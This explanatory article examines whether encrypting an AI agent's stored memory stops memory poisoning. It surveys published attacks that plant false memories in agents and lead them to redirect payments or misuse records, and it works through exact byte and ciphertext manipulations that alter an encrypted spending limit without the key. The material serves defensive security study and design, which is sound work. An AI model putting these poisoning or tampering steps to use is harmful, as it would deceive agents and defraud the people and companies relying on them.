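# Encrypted memory for AI agents and what cryptographic checks can keep from the model

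## How an agent's memory works and who can tamper with it

Encrypted memory is a proposed safeguard for AI agents, programs in which a language model does tasks by calling tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment system. Many agents save notes, past conversations and documents outside the model and read them back in later sessions. Anyone who can change this saved material, called the agent's memory, can change what the agent does. Security researchers call such tampering memory poisoning. Cryptography might help if a developer encrypts the stored entries, hoping that an unauthorised write will decrypt to something useless, or has software verify each entry before the model reads it. The protection either method gives depends on how the memory works and what the attacker can reach.

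Agents need memory because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Each call starts with a block of text called the context, and anything the surrounding software does not save afterwards is lost. Companies that run commercial chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude hold the conversation history on their own servers, which largely keeps third parties from altering it. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Context manipulation attacks* that many agents lack this protection because their memory is stored on the user's device or with an outside cloud provider. That memory may be in plain text. In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (2026), Chris Latimer, who heads the agent-memory company Vectorize, described finding passwords and sensitive documents stored this way on developers' workstations, in cloud memory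 services and in ordinary text files. This is one vendor's account and does not show how common the practice is.

### One entry, from writing to use

Suppose a company has an agent that orders supplies. The finance department lowers the spending limit from 20,000 to 5,000 euros and tells the agent: "The spending limit is 5,000 euros per purchase. Anything above that needs the finance director's approval."

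The agent first has to save the sentence about the spending limit. In the simplest case, the model responds to the message by producing a call to a save function, with the sentence as its argument. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four channels through which agents write to long-term memory, and an explicit request is only one of them. The developer's standing instructions may also tell the model to save anything that seems relevant. When a session ends or the context fills up, the software may have the model summarise what happened and store the summary. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. The sentence could therefore enter memory from a PDF that the agent opened for some other purpose, without anyone asking the agent to save it.

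Before storing the sentence, the software passes it through an embedding model, which returns a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents the text. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings. The memory entry consists of the text, its embedding and some metadata, such as the date and the account that wrote it. Real systems vary a good deal. Some store linked notes, some extract single facts, and some build a graph of people and things.

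Two weeks later an employee asks the agent to order a printer for 7,000 euros. The software computes an embedding of this request and compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a request q and an entry k, with E standing for the embedding model,

similarity(q, k) = E(q) · E(k) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(k)‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in space. The software takes the K entries with the highest scores, and K is often small, perhaps three to five. With luck the spending limit is among them.

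Finally, the software combines the text of those entries with the employee's request and sends both to the model as one context. The model uses the limit to generate a request for the finance director's approval. The embedding stays in the database, and the model receives readable text. If the memory is encrypted, somebody therefore has to decrypt the entry before this last step.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) write the same cycle as two formulas in *MemoryDojo*. Before session t, the software retrieves context(t) = ρ(M(t−1), request(t)), where M(t−1) is the memory after the previous session and ρ is the search. After the session, it computes M(t) = U(M(t−1), session(t)), where U covers any extracting, merging or rewriting the system does when it saves. The second formula explains why a falsehood can remain in memory after the original entry is deleted. If the agent acts on that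 entry in one session, the record of the session may carry the falsehood into a new entry. Yang and colleagues observed this kind of spread in all five memory systems they tested, even though their software left retrieved text out of each new write.

### Why the model cannot tell a planted entry from a genuine one

If an attacker changes "5,000" to "50,000", the search still finds the entry because it is still about spending limits. The agent then orders the printer without asking anyone.

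Nothing in the sentence shows that it was changed. Dash and colleagues trace the problem to two limits of current language models. A model processes its whole context as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), with no structural division between instructions and data. It also cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from when several sources share a context. A developer can add labels, such as a line identifying the following text as stored memory, but the labels are also text and would appear above the planted entry just as they do above the genuine one.

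A false entry can also look plausible, such as one that gives a company's spending limit as 50,000 euros, a limit many companies have. A careful model might notice that two entries disagree, or that an entry contradicts the request, and ask about it. But if the attacker has replaced the only entry on the subject, the model has nothing to compare it with. The software needs evidence of where the text came from that is separate from the text itself, and people hope cryptography can supply it.

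### Changing the storage directly

Early work on this threat assumed that the attacker could already write to the store. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who could add a few entries to an agent's memory or knowledge base and knew its embedding model. They then searched for a trigger phrase that would bring the planted entries to the top of the search results whenever it appeared in a request, without affecting other requests. They tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health records agent, with planted entries making up less than 0.1 percent of the store. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80 percent. According to the body of the paper, the search returned the planted entries in 82 percent of cases, and the attack worked from end to end in 63 percent. If attack success rate means the share of trials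 in which the agent gives the attacker's intended answer or takes the intended action, the 63 percent figure should be used for comparison with other attacks. The attack also requires the trigger phrase to appear in the victim's request, which is a demanding condition.

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked software in actual use, without needing a trigger. Their target was ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media, which stores conversation history in an external database. They inserted a false instruction about payments into one agent's database. A user then made a genuine request for a transfer to a named recipient, and the agent sent the funds to the attacker's address on a test network, with no malicious web page involved.

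Patlan and colleagues concede that this route is harder, since the attacker needs access to the database, but they consider it feasible because many ElizaOS agents use online storage. In the paper on web agents, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues also cite a publicly accessible database at the AI company DeepSeek that exposed chat contexts and access tokens. The incident shows that such databases are sometimes left open, but it isn't evidence that anyone altered an agent's memory there.

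A success rate can't be calculated from a single transfer, so the ElizaOS researchers also built CrAIBench, a simulated benchmark with more than 150 blockchain tasks. They compared false memories with prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in outside content such as a web page or a tool's output. Prompt injection almost never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7, a strong model at the time, while false memories succeeded in 55.1 percent of trials with the most advanced model tested. The researchers put the false memories directly into the prompt, so this figure measures how often the model acts on a false memory it has been given, not whether a memory search would have retrieved it. The results are also limited to models from early 2025.

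Training can evidently teach a model to distrust certain kinds of memory entry, which complicates the claim that models cannot tell when a memory is false. In the same work, Patlan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of false memories, and attack success on simple tasks fell from 85.1 to 1.7 percent. This training may not protect against other kinds of tampering, such as an altered spending limit, which contains no strange command to distrust, because the examples came from the same narrow field of blockchain commands as the test.

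### Getting the agent to save the falsehood

An attacker with no access to the database can try to get the agent to write false entries into its own memory. Patlan and colleagues also showed this on ElizaOS. They sent an agent a message containing a false history on the chat platform Discord, and the software stored it. The agent used the same memory for all its users, so when a different user on the social network X later asked it to transfer money, it sent the money to the attacker, again on a test network.

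Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, developed this route into a method called MINJA and tested it. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send queries and read the answers. The aim is to make the agent confuse two things, such as by answering a question about one patient with another patient's data. The attacker's queries lead the agent to produce faulty reasoning itself, which it then stores as a record of past work. When the victim asks a similar question, the memory search returns the faulty records as examples and the model imitates them.

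Across three agents and four datasets, 98.2 percent of the attempts put a malicious record into memory. The average attack success rate was 76.8 percent overall, and ranged from 57.0 percent on one set of hospital records to 98.9 percent on a simulated web shop. These results depend on conditions that favoured the attacker. All users shared one memory, which started with four records or none, and only a few dozen honest queries competed with the attacker's. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest queries from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9 to 31.1 percent on the harder hospital dataset but stayed above 80 percent on the other two datasets in that comparison. Giving each user a separate memory would block the plain form of the attack, but Dong and colleagues argue that an attacker could still take over someone's account.

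Filtering the queries worked unevenly. A detection prompt written for the hospital agent caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on one hospital dataset but none of 135 on the shopping agent. A general prompt did better elsewhere, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on that hospital dataset.

The spending limit suggests a simpler attack, which is to state a false fact in a document that the agent will read. Dash and colleagues tested this, among other attacks, on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. HERMES saved the false fact in 64.50 percent of cases and OpenClaw in 8.33 percent. Of the saved facts, 42.12 percent affected a later session on HERMES and 5.93 percent on OpenClaw. Overall, the false fact was saved and then affected a later session in about 27 percent of attempts on HERMES and about half a percent on OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the saving step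 alone, so their headline figures are not directly comparable with MINJA's. Both agents ran on the same model, and the difference comes from their memory design. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw searches memory only when the model calls for it.

In MemoryDojo, the most recent study (November 2026), Yang and colleagues added one malicious text to one tool result, then let an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna continue with ordinary tasks. Four of the five memory systems saved some version of the text in nearly every run, and the fifth, Mem0, did so in 61 percent. The systems did not always retrieve what they had saved. Graphiti returned the planted material in only a third of later tasks, and in one banking run it stored the text word for word but its search returned facts that omitted it. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in 8 to 21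 percent of later tasks, depending on the memory system. After the researchers tuned the text to each system, the range was 9 to 46 percent.

A fuller memory helped here too. When the memory already held about fifty earlier conversations and the tasks came from several fields, the share of affected tasks fell to between 0 and 5 percent. But for the worst-affected system, 45 percent of runs still contained at least one later task in which the attack succeeded, and where a spending limit is at stake, one such task may be enough to cause harm.

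### Four attackers

The attackers in these cases have quite different powers, so a defence that stops one may do nothing against another. They fall into four types.

| Attacker | Powers | What this attacker could do to the spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Can write to the storage, but holds no key and cannot use the authorised write path | Overwrite "5,000" with "50,000" in the database |
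| Authorised writer | A user, tool or agent component whose writes the system accepts and signs | Have the agent save "The limit is now 50,000 euros" |
| Storage operator | Runs the database without holding a key; can do what an outsider can, and can also replay old copies or withhold entries | Return last year's entry with the limit of 20,000 euros, or no entry at all |
| Key holder | Has a secret key, or can make the component that holds it use it | Write "50,000" and attach a valid cryptographic tag |

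The person who edited the ElizaOS agent's database was an outsider. The MINJA attacker counts as an authorised writer, because the agent saved every malicious record through its normal write path and would have signed each one had it signed its entries. AgentPoison covers both kinds of attacker. Chen and colleagues justify their attacker's access by noting that a third party may host the memory and that anyone can edit Wikipedia pages that an agent later takes in. The host tampers with storage directly, while the system accepts the Wikipedia editor's text as a normal update.

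### The cryptographic tools

Encryption turns readable text into ciphertext, which only someone with the right key can turn back. The other tools leave the text readable and help detect changes or establish who wrote it.

A hash function computes a short value of fixed length, the hash, from a text of any length. Changing one character of the spending limit gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so an outsider who rewrites the entry can also replace a hash stored beside it. The software therefore needs a reference copy of the hash that the outsider cannot change, or some proof of who made the hash.

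The finance system can supply that proof with a secret key, a long random number known only to the parties meant to use it. It uses the key to compute a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that depends on both the key and the entry. The agent's software, which holds the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the entry if the two tags differ. Because both sides hold the key, either can forge the other's tags, so a MAC cannot show which of them wrote an entry.

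A digital signature removes that ambiguity. The owner signs with a private key that no one else has, and others can use the matching public key to check signatures but not to make them. *Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems* (Torra and Bras-Amorós, 2026) sketches a knowledge base in which three agents each sign the hashes of the statements they contribute, so a reader can confirm which agent supplied each statement.

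All of this requires a safe place for the keys. An enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A company can keep its keys and run the checking software in an enclave, even on a rented server. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) classes enclaves among "trusted computers", which can also issue a certificate that a particular program produced a given output from a given input.

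### Five things one might want to know about an entry

Cryptography can give data several kinds of security, and data can have one without the others. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people cannot read the entry, so a supplier who steals the database does not learn how much the agent may spend without asking. Integrity means that nobody has changed the entry without authorisation, for example from 5,000 to 50,000 on the disk. Authenticity means that the entry comes from the source it names, here the finance department.

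Freshness means that the entry is the latest version. A valid signature doesn't prove this, because a storage operator can return last year's limit of 20,000 euros with last year's signature, which is still valid. Torra and Bras-Amorós write that hashes and signatures will make malicious manipulation impossible even when a third party hosts the memory, which holds for altered entries but not for outdated ones.

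Truth is a different kind of property because it depends on the world outside the database. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. A trusted computer can guarantee that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. They add that a trustworthy source is often a good proxy for trustworthy data, which usually seems fair for a finance department. But if someone there types an extra zero in a limit, by accident or for a bribe, the agent will receive an authentic, up-to-date entry with the wrong limit.

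## What happens when an outsider changes an ordinary encrypted entry

Suppose the company encrypts its agent's memory, and an outsider without the key changes a few bytes of the stored spending limit. The result depends on how the software applies the cipher, though many people expect the changed bytes to always decrypt to nonsense. NIST's *Block Cipher Modes of Operation in the SP 800-38 Series* (2023), a review by the US standards agency of its own recommendations, mentions numerous incorrect statements in online forums that a damaged ciphertext leaves the text largely unrecoverable.

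The usual cipher, AES, scrambles exactly 16 bytes at a time under a secret key. Most memory entries are longer, so the software needs a rule for applying AES to a text of any length. Cryptographers call such a rule a mode of operation. If the spending limit starts at the beginning of a block, its first sentence falls into these pieces:

"The spending lim" | "it is 5,000 euro" | "s per purchase. "

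### Counter mode lets the outsider choose the new amount

In counter mode, the software never puts the text itself through AES. It encrypts a series of counter values, using each only once under the same key, and gets a stream of random-looking bytes called the keystream. It then combines the keystream with the text by exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Dworkin (2001), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, defines the mode for a plaintext block P, a ciphertext block C and a keystream block O as

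C = P ⊕ O for encryption, and P = C ⊕ O for decryption.

XORing twice with the same value cancels out. If the outsider replaces C with C ⊕ D, where D is any pattern of bits, the software computes

(C ⊕ D) ⊕ O = P ⊕ D.

An outsider who flips bits in the encrypted entry flips the same bits in the decrypted text, and needs neither the key nor the keystream to choose which ones. Cryptographers call encryption with this weakness malleable.

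Take a second entry that limits software purchases to 1,000 euros. Computers store the digit 1 as hex 31 and the digit 9 as hex 39, and the two differ in one bit, hex 08. Suppose the keystream byte at that position is hex A7, which the outsider cannot see:

- stored byte: 31 ⊕ A7 = 96
- byte after the outsider's change: 96 ⊕ 08 = 9E
- decrypted byte: 9E ⊕ A7 = 39

The limit is now 9,000 euros. An outsider can change the main spending limit just as easily. XORing the comma in "5,000" (hex 2C) with hex 1C turns it into a zero (hex 30), and the agent reads "50000 euros per purchase". The text keeps its length, and no other character changes.

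The outsider must know where the amount is and which character is there now. An employee who remembers the wording knows both. Others can use the length as a clue, because a counter-mode ciphertext is as long as its text. NIST gives the example of telling an encrypted "cat" from an encrypted "fish". A wrong guess leaves an odd character; for example, hex 08 turns a 2 into a colon.

### CBC and XTS garble one block and leave the rest

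Cipher block chaining (CBC), an older mode, does put the text through AES. To decrypt a block, the software reverses AES and XORs the result with the previous ciphertext block. Changing a few bits of one ciphertext block turns that block's text into random bytes and flips the same bits in the next block's text. An outsider who wants a higher limit applies the change for the comma to the ciphertext block before the one that contains it. Decryption then produces 16 random bytes followed by "it is 50000 euros per purchase."

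In CBC, the first block has no predecessor, so the software XORs it with an initialisation vector, a starting value that usually sits unencrypted beside the ciphertext. Dworkin warns that anyone who can alter that value can change chosen bits of the first block without damaging the others, which leaves no garbled text. If an entry began "Limit: 5,000 euros", an outsider could change the amount as easily in CBC as in counter mode.

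XTS is the encryption mode for disks. According to NIST, Microsoft's BitLocker has used it by default since Windows 10, and Android uses it for the contents of files. It encrypts each 16-byte block separately and ties the result to the block's position, so a block moved elsewhere on the disk decrypts to garbage. If the outsider changes any bit of the second block, the software gets "The spending lim", then 16 random bytes, then "s per purchase." The sentence about the finance director's approval is unchanged. The outsider cannot choose the new amount but can choose which blocks to garble, and could instead garble the approval rule and leave the amount alone.

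Dworkin (2010), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, a later part of the same series, says XTS protects more against manipulation than the other modes that only hide the text. He adds that it cannot detect a change because its designers wanted encrypted data to be no larger than the original, which left no room for a tag.

John Preuß Mattsson of the telecoms company Ericsson, however, objected in comments published by NIST (2023) that XTS is not acceptable as a general-purpose mode for stored data, partly because an attacker can put back old data block by block. Suppose an outsider copied the disk last year, when the same position held "The spending limit is 20,000 euros per purchase." Restoring only the second block from that copy gives "The spending limit is 20,000 eurs per purchase", which is misspelled but states a false limit. This attack works only if the new text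 overwrote the old text in place, which databases often avoid.

NIST has since decided to revise the XTS recommendation and is developing a new family of ciphers, called accordions, that treat a text of any length as one block. With such a cipher, a change anywhere would garble the whole encrypted unit. This comes closest to the original hope, but the software would still have to detect the garbling.

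### What the agent does with random bytes

NIST points out that disk encryption always returns some plaintext, even if someone has altered the ciphertext. The program that reads the plaintext must then handle any corruption. Sixteen random bytes form valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, only about once in ten thousand times, so a strict decoder will usually report an error. A lenient decoder replaces each unreadable byte with a placeholder and continues. The model then receives an entry about a spending limit with the amount missing, and it might ask the employee or guess.

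The software may also skip an entry it cannot read. The attacker's write is then unusable, as promised, but nobody detects it. The model sees no limit, so the agent may order the 7,000-euro printer without asking anyone, which helps the attacker as much as a forged limit of 50,000 euros would.

Programmers have sensible reasons to skip unreadable data elsewhere. Server code in Google's Chromium project ignores login cookies it cannot decrypt and assumes they have expired, which does no harm because the user can log in again. But an agent cannot ask for a missing memory if it has no other record that the memory existed. OpenAI's documentation for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, describes an encrypted conversation store that deliberately and silently ignores items past their expiry date. The store's encryption format, Fernet, produces the same error for an expired item as for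 an altered one, so a developer who handles that error by skipping the item may lose the evidence of an attack along with the old messages.

Adding a checksum to the text before encrypting it, then checking it after decryption, does not reliably detect deliberate changes. An ordinary checksum catches accidental changes, but it involves no secret, so an attacker who can predict how a change to the ciphertext affects the text can often correct the checksum to match. NIST describes how this approach failed in version 1.5 of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Attackers found a way around the checksum, and a patch meant to detect the attack introduced a second vulnerability that let them run their own code.

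Some altered entries do harm before the model reads anything. Agents often save whole program objects, which the software must rebuild when it loads them. LangChain's reference for LangGraph, its framework for agents, warns that an attacker who can write directly to the database of saved states may be able to run code when the software loads a state. The software therefore has to check each entry before parsing it.

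### Authenticated encryption rejects the change

Authenticated encryption supplies that check. A common form is Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which uses the malleable counter mode for secrecy and adds a tag made with the secret key. It works as follows:

1. The software picks a nonce, a number it has never used before with this key. In GCM this is usually 96 bits long.
2. It encrypts the text in counter mode, using the nonce to set the counters.
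3. It computes a tag from the nonce, the ciphertext and any associated data. Associated data is information that the tag protects but that the software does not encrypt, such as the entry's owner.
4. It stores the nonce, the ciphertext and the tag.
5. When it later reads the entry, it computes the tag again from what the database returned and compares the two. If they differ, it reports an error and releases no text.

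The outsider can still flip the bits that encrypt the comma, but the stored tag will no longer match the entry. A random guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The outsider also cannot test guesses in private, because only software that holds the key can check them, and the company can log each failure.

In *Authenticated Encryption*, Bellare and Namprempre (2000) explain why encryption needs a tag as well. They treat privacy and integrity as separate goals and define two strengths of integrity. Integrity of plaintexts means that an attacker cannot produce a ciphertext that decrypts to a message the key holder never encrypted. Integrity of ciphertexts is stricter: the attacker cannot produce any new ciphertext that the software accepts. Counter mode can hide a text well and still provide neither kind of integrity, as the altered spending limit shows.

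They also compared three ways of combining encryption with a MAC. A developer can compute the MAC over the text and send it along with the ciphertext, compute it over the text and encrypt both, or encrypt first and compute the MAC over the ciphertext. For each method and each definition of security, they gave a proof or a counterexample. Namprempre, Rogaway and Shrimpton recall in *Reconsidering Generic Composition* that most people concluded that only the last method works in general, though many caveats have come up since. The CBC example suggests that an outsider can still rewrite the first block if the MAC covers the ciphertext but not the initialisation vector.

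A developer can avoid most such traps by using a ready-made authenticated encryption mode. NIST's *Authentication for Confidentiality Modes* recommends using these modes by default wherever feasible and omitting authentication only where the data cannot grow. Agent memory entries can grow, so there is room for the 28 bytes that a nonce and a full tag add to each one.

If software using GCM repeats a nonce with the same key, an attacker can recover the secret that protects the tags, as NIST notes, and then forge them. Copying a running server or restoring it from a backup can cause this if the software generates nonces from a counter and the counter is copied or restored too.

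### Tying an entry to its owner and place

A correct tag shows that someone with the key encrypted an entry, but doesn't by itself show that the entry belongs where the software found it. Suppose the procurement director's agent has an entry with a limit of 50,000 euros, and an outsider copies the entry's nonce, ciphertext and tag into the record of a junior buyer's agent. If both agents use the same key, the copied entry decrypts and its tag is correct.

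Shared keys are common enough for this to matter. The built-in encryption in LangChain's agent server uses one key for the whole deployment, and a company that wants a key for each customer has to write its own handlers. OpenAI's encrypted store derives a different key for each session from a master key and the session's name, so items from one session do not decrypt in another. Entries within a session still share a key, so they can be swapped unless something else distinguishes them.

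Associated data can do this without extra keys. When the software saves the buyer's limit, it includes a line such as "owner: buyer 12; entry: 17; purpose: spending limit" when computing the tag. When it reads entry 17 for that buyer, it builds the same line again. The software tagged the director's entry with a different owner and number, so the copied entry fails the check. The purpose field also stops the outsider from passing off a remark from the buyer's old conversations, such as a request for a 50,000-euro limit, as one of the company's rules.

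The reading software must take the owner from the logged-in user's identity, not from the database row, because an outsider can copy the row's owner field along with the ciphertext. The tag should also cover the embedding. Otherwise an outsider can give an irrelevant entry the embedding of the spending limit, and the search will return that entry instead of the limit. Checking the embedding detects an entry that a forged embedding brought into the results, but not one that a forged embedding kept out. None of these checks stops someone from restoring an old copy of entry 17, whose owner, number and purpose are still correct.

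### Encryption at rest protects against a stolen disk

Companies often encrypt stored data at a lower level, in the disk or database, which is called encryption at rest. The database or operating system holds the key, encrypts whatever it writes to storage and decrypts it for any application that connects with a valid login. Someone who steals the disk gets only ciphertext.

An attacker who has the database password can connect as any application would and send an ordinary command to change the limit to 50,000 euros, without touching the ciphertext. The database encrypts the false entry and, if it uses authenticated encryption, adds a valid tag. Someone who found a database open to the internet, as DeepSeek's was, could do the same if it accepted writes. Encryption at rest would not have stopped the false payment instruction in the ElizaOS database if the edit went through the database's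 normal interface.

What matters, then, is which component encrypts:

| Component that encrypts | Attacker who alters the disk | Attacker with a database login | Attacker who gets the agent to save a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk, using XTS | Can garble chosen blocks | Can read and rewrite entries | Succeeds |
| Database, using authenticated encryption | Changes fail the check | Can read and rewrite entries | Succeeds |
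| Agent's software, using authenticated encryption | Changes fail the check | Cannot read entries; changes fail the check | Succeeds |

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* treats encryption at rest and integrity as separate controls for agent memory. Amazon's memory service keeps an append-only history of changes, but AWS acknowledges that this history does not reveal whether someone altered a record outside the normal process. For sensitive records, AWS recommends adding a message authentication code (MAC) and limiting where each agent can write.

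AWS's claim that such checks catch poisoning attempts before the data influences a decision is true only of changes made after the software computed the MAC. A record that was false from the start passes. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending agent memory, points out that attackers can use the agent's normal write path, which is why the last column of the table is the same in every row.

Encrypting in the agent's software also makes the security of the machine that runs it more important. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out that a cloud provider controlling the layer beneath a virtual machine can read the agent's context in plain text, whatever the application does to protect it. The text may therefore be exposed on the server even if the encrypted database is safe.

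A database that holds only ciphertext also cannot search what it stores, and OpenAI's documentation warns that searching by content works poorly on its encrypted sessions. A developer who encrypts the embeddings too must either decrypt them for every search or use homomorphic encryption, which can compare them in encrypted form but is malleable by design.

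## Why homomorphic encryption does not by itself stop forged writes

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the secret key can read. With it, a company could keep its agent's memory in a rented database that searches the entries without being able to read them. But the operations that make the search possible can also change the entries, so an outsider who cannot read a spending limit stored there may still be able to raise it.

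### Four algorithms and three keys

Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCrypt*, a framework from the bank J.P. Morgan for protecting data that agents pass to one another, describe fully homomorphic encryption as four algorithms. "Fully" means that the scheme can carry out any computation, where older schemes could only add or only multiply. If m is a message, c a ciphertext and f a computation, the algorithms are:

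- KeyGen(λ) → (sk, pk, evk) makes a secret key, a public key and an evaluation key. The number λ sets the level of security.
- Encrypt(pk, m) → c encrypts a message with the public key.
- Eval(evk, c, f) → c′ computes on the ciphertext with the evaluation key. The result c′ is an encryption of f(m).
- Decrypt(sk, c′) → f(m) reads the result with the secret key.

Anyone with the public key can encrypt a new message, and anyone with the evaluation key can compute on existing ciphertexts. Only the holder of the secret key can decrypt them. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with only two keys, in which the public key is also used for evaluation.

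For an encrypted memory, the company would keep the secret key on the agent's server, give the public key to every program that saves entries, and give the evaluation key to the database. When an employee makes a request, the agent's software encrypts its embedding. The database multiplies that embedding by each stored embedding, number by number, and adds up the products to get encrypted similarity scores. The agent's software decrypts the scores and fetches the highest-scoring entries.

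The basic security requirement for homomorphic encryption concerns only reading. Someone without the secret key must be unable to tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains, even if they chose both messages. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, and an outsider who encrypts "The spending limit is 50,000 euros per purchase" and puts it in the database does not violate this requirement.

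### Raising the limit without reading it

Changing an existing entry is just as easy. The Paillier scheme, which Pascal Paillier published in 1999, shows this well because it fits on a page. It can add encrypted numbers but cannot multiply two of them. The public key consists of a number n, which is the product of two secret primes, and a number g. To encrypt a whole number m between 0 and n − 1, the software picks a random r that shares no factor with n and computes

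c = gᵐ · rⁿ mod n²,

where "mod n²" means the remainder after division by n².

Take n = 15 and g = 16, so that n² = 225. Anyone can see that 15 is 3 times 5, so this key protects nothing, but a real n with more than 600 digits works the same way. Suppose the memory stores the spending limit in thousands of euros, as the number 5. The company encrypts it with r = 7:

16⁵ · 7¹⁵ mod 225 = 193.

The outsider sees 193 in the database and cannot read it. Using the public key and r = 2, the outsider encrypts the number 4:

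16⁴ · 2¹⁵ mod 225 = 173.

Then the outsider multiplies the two ciphertexts and stores the result in place of the old one:

193 · 173 mod 225 = 89.

To decrypt 89, the agent's software uses the secret primes. It takes the least common multiple of 3 − 1 and 5 − 1, which is 4, and proceeds as follows:

1. It raises the ciphertext to that power: 89⁴ mod 225 = 91.
2. It subtracts 1 and divides by n: (91 − 1) / 15 = 6.
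3. It multiplies by the inverse of 4 modulo 15, which is also 4 because 4 · 4 leaves remainder 1: 6 · 4 mod 15 = 9.

The limit is now 9,000 euros. Multiplying the ciphertexts added the exponents of g, and so added the messages. Nobody can detect the change by inspecting the ciphertext, because the company would also have stored 89 if it had encrypted 9 itself with r = 14.

The outsider does not need to know the current limit. Squaring 193 gives 124 modulo 225, which decrypts to 10, so the limit has doubled. Raising a ciphertext to the power k multiplies its message by k. An outsider could use this to change how encrypted embeddings rank in a search. If the software normalised the embeddings before encrypting them and no longer divides by their length, multiplying every number in an embedding by ten also multiplies its similarity score by ten. Doing this to the embedding of last year's spending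 limit could make it outrank this year's. Multiplying the embedding of the current limit by zero would push it towards the bottom of the search results.

With n = 15, writing a random number into the database will also often give the agent a random but plausible limit. There are 120 numbers below 225 that share no factor with 15, and each is a valid ciphertext, with eight for every possible limit from 0 to 14. With a real key, the decrypted number would almost certainly have hundreds of digits, and a developer could reject it by setting a maximum. The maximum only stops random writes, because a limit of 9 is well within any sensible range.

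Most current schemes rest on a different mathematical problem, but they are malleable too. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, give the decryption rule of one of them, called BV. A ciphertext is a pair (c₀, c₁), and the software computes

Decrypt(sk, (c₀, c₁)) = c₀ + c₁ · sk mod t,

where t is the size of the message range. An outsider who adds 4 to c₀ adds 4 to the message, and uses no key at all to do so.

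### When a forged entry really is unusable

A forged write could fail if the encryption key is secret or if a check rejects invalid ciphertexts before decryption. People sometimes assume that either safeguard is enough.

Keeping the encryption key secret stops outsiders from using it to encrypt their own text. A company can do this if only its own software writes to the memory. In a scheme like BV, though, an outsider can still add 4 to c₀, or store the pair (9, 0), which decrypts to 9 whatever the secret key is. A secret encryption key makes forged text decrypt to random text only if outsiders also cannot change a ciphertext in a predictable way. Even then, the software itself has to notice that the text is random.

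Some ordinary public-key encryption schemes detect any alteration of a ciphertext, but they don't stop an outsider from adding a forged entry. Encrypting requires only the public key, not a secret one, so the outsider can follow the same steps as an honest writer and the new entry passes the check.

Authenticated encryption combines the two, since the outsider has no key with which to compute the tag that the software checks.

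| Protection | Outsider adds a new entry | Outsider alters an existing entry |
|---|---|---|
| HE with a public encryption key | Works | Works |
| HE with a secret encryption key, no check | Works in schemes like BV | Works |
| Ordinary public-key encryption with a check | Works | Fails the check |
| Authenticated encryption | Fails the check | Fails the check |

A developer cannot simply build the same check into HE, because it would reject every altered ciphertext, including the encrypted similarity scores that the database is supposed to compute. Viand and colleagues note that fully homomorphic encryption therefore cannot reach the highest standard level of security against an attacker who can get ciphertexts decrypted. At that level, the attacker can have any ciphertext decrypted except the target. With HE, the attacker can add 1 to the encrypted value, have the new ciphertext decrypted,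 and subtract 1 to recover the original value.

### How a forged entry can expose the secret key

An outsider who can submit ciphertexts may also learn the secret key, which could be worse than a false limit. In BV, the pair (0, 1) decrypts to 0 + 1 · sk, which is the key itself under suitable parameters. If an outsider stored this pair as a memory entry and got the agent to repeat the decrypted content, the outsider could read the whole memory.

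Software can easily reject the pair (0, 1), but ciphertexts from the evaluation key are harder to detect. In most schemes, this key consists of encryptions of values derived from the secret key, and Viand and colleagues explain that these look like any other ciphertext. An attacker who gets one decrypted learns something about the secret key, and the database holds all of them.

An attacker can also learn from decryption failures. Current schemes hide each message with a little random noise, which grows with every computation, and too much noise makes decryption give a wrong value. The attacker can craft a ciphertext that decrypts correctly under some secret keys but not others, then watch whether the client repeats the request or breaks off. Each reaction reveals a little more about the key. Viand and colleagues cite practical attacks of this sort against all the major schemes. An agent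 that retries whenever an entry makes no sense would give an attacker many such observations.

One popular kind of HE can leak its key even if nobody tampers with anything. Embeddings are lists of decimal fractions, for which developers often choose CKKS, a scheme that calculates approximately and treats the noise as a rounding error. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that this is dangerous when the owner shares decrypted results. The decrypted value is the message m plus a small error e, and it satisfies

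c₀ + c₁ · sk = m + e.

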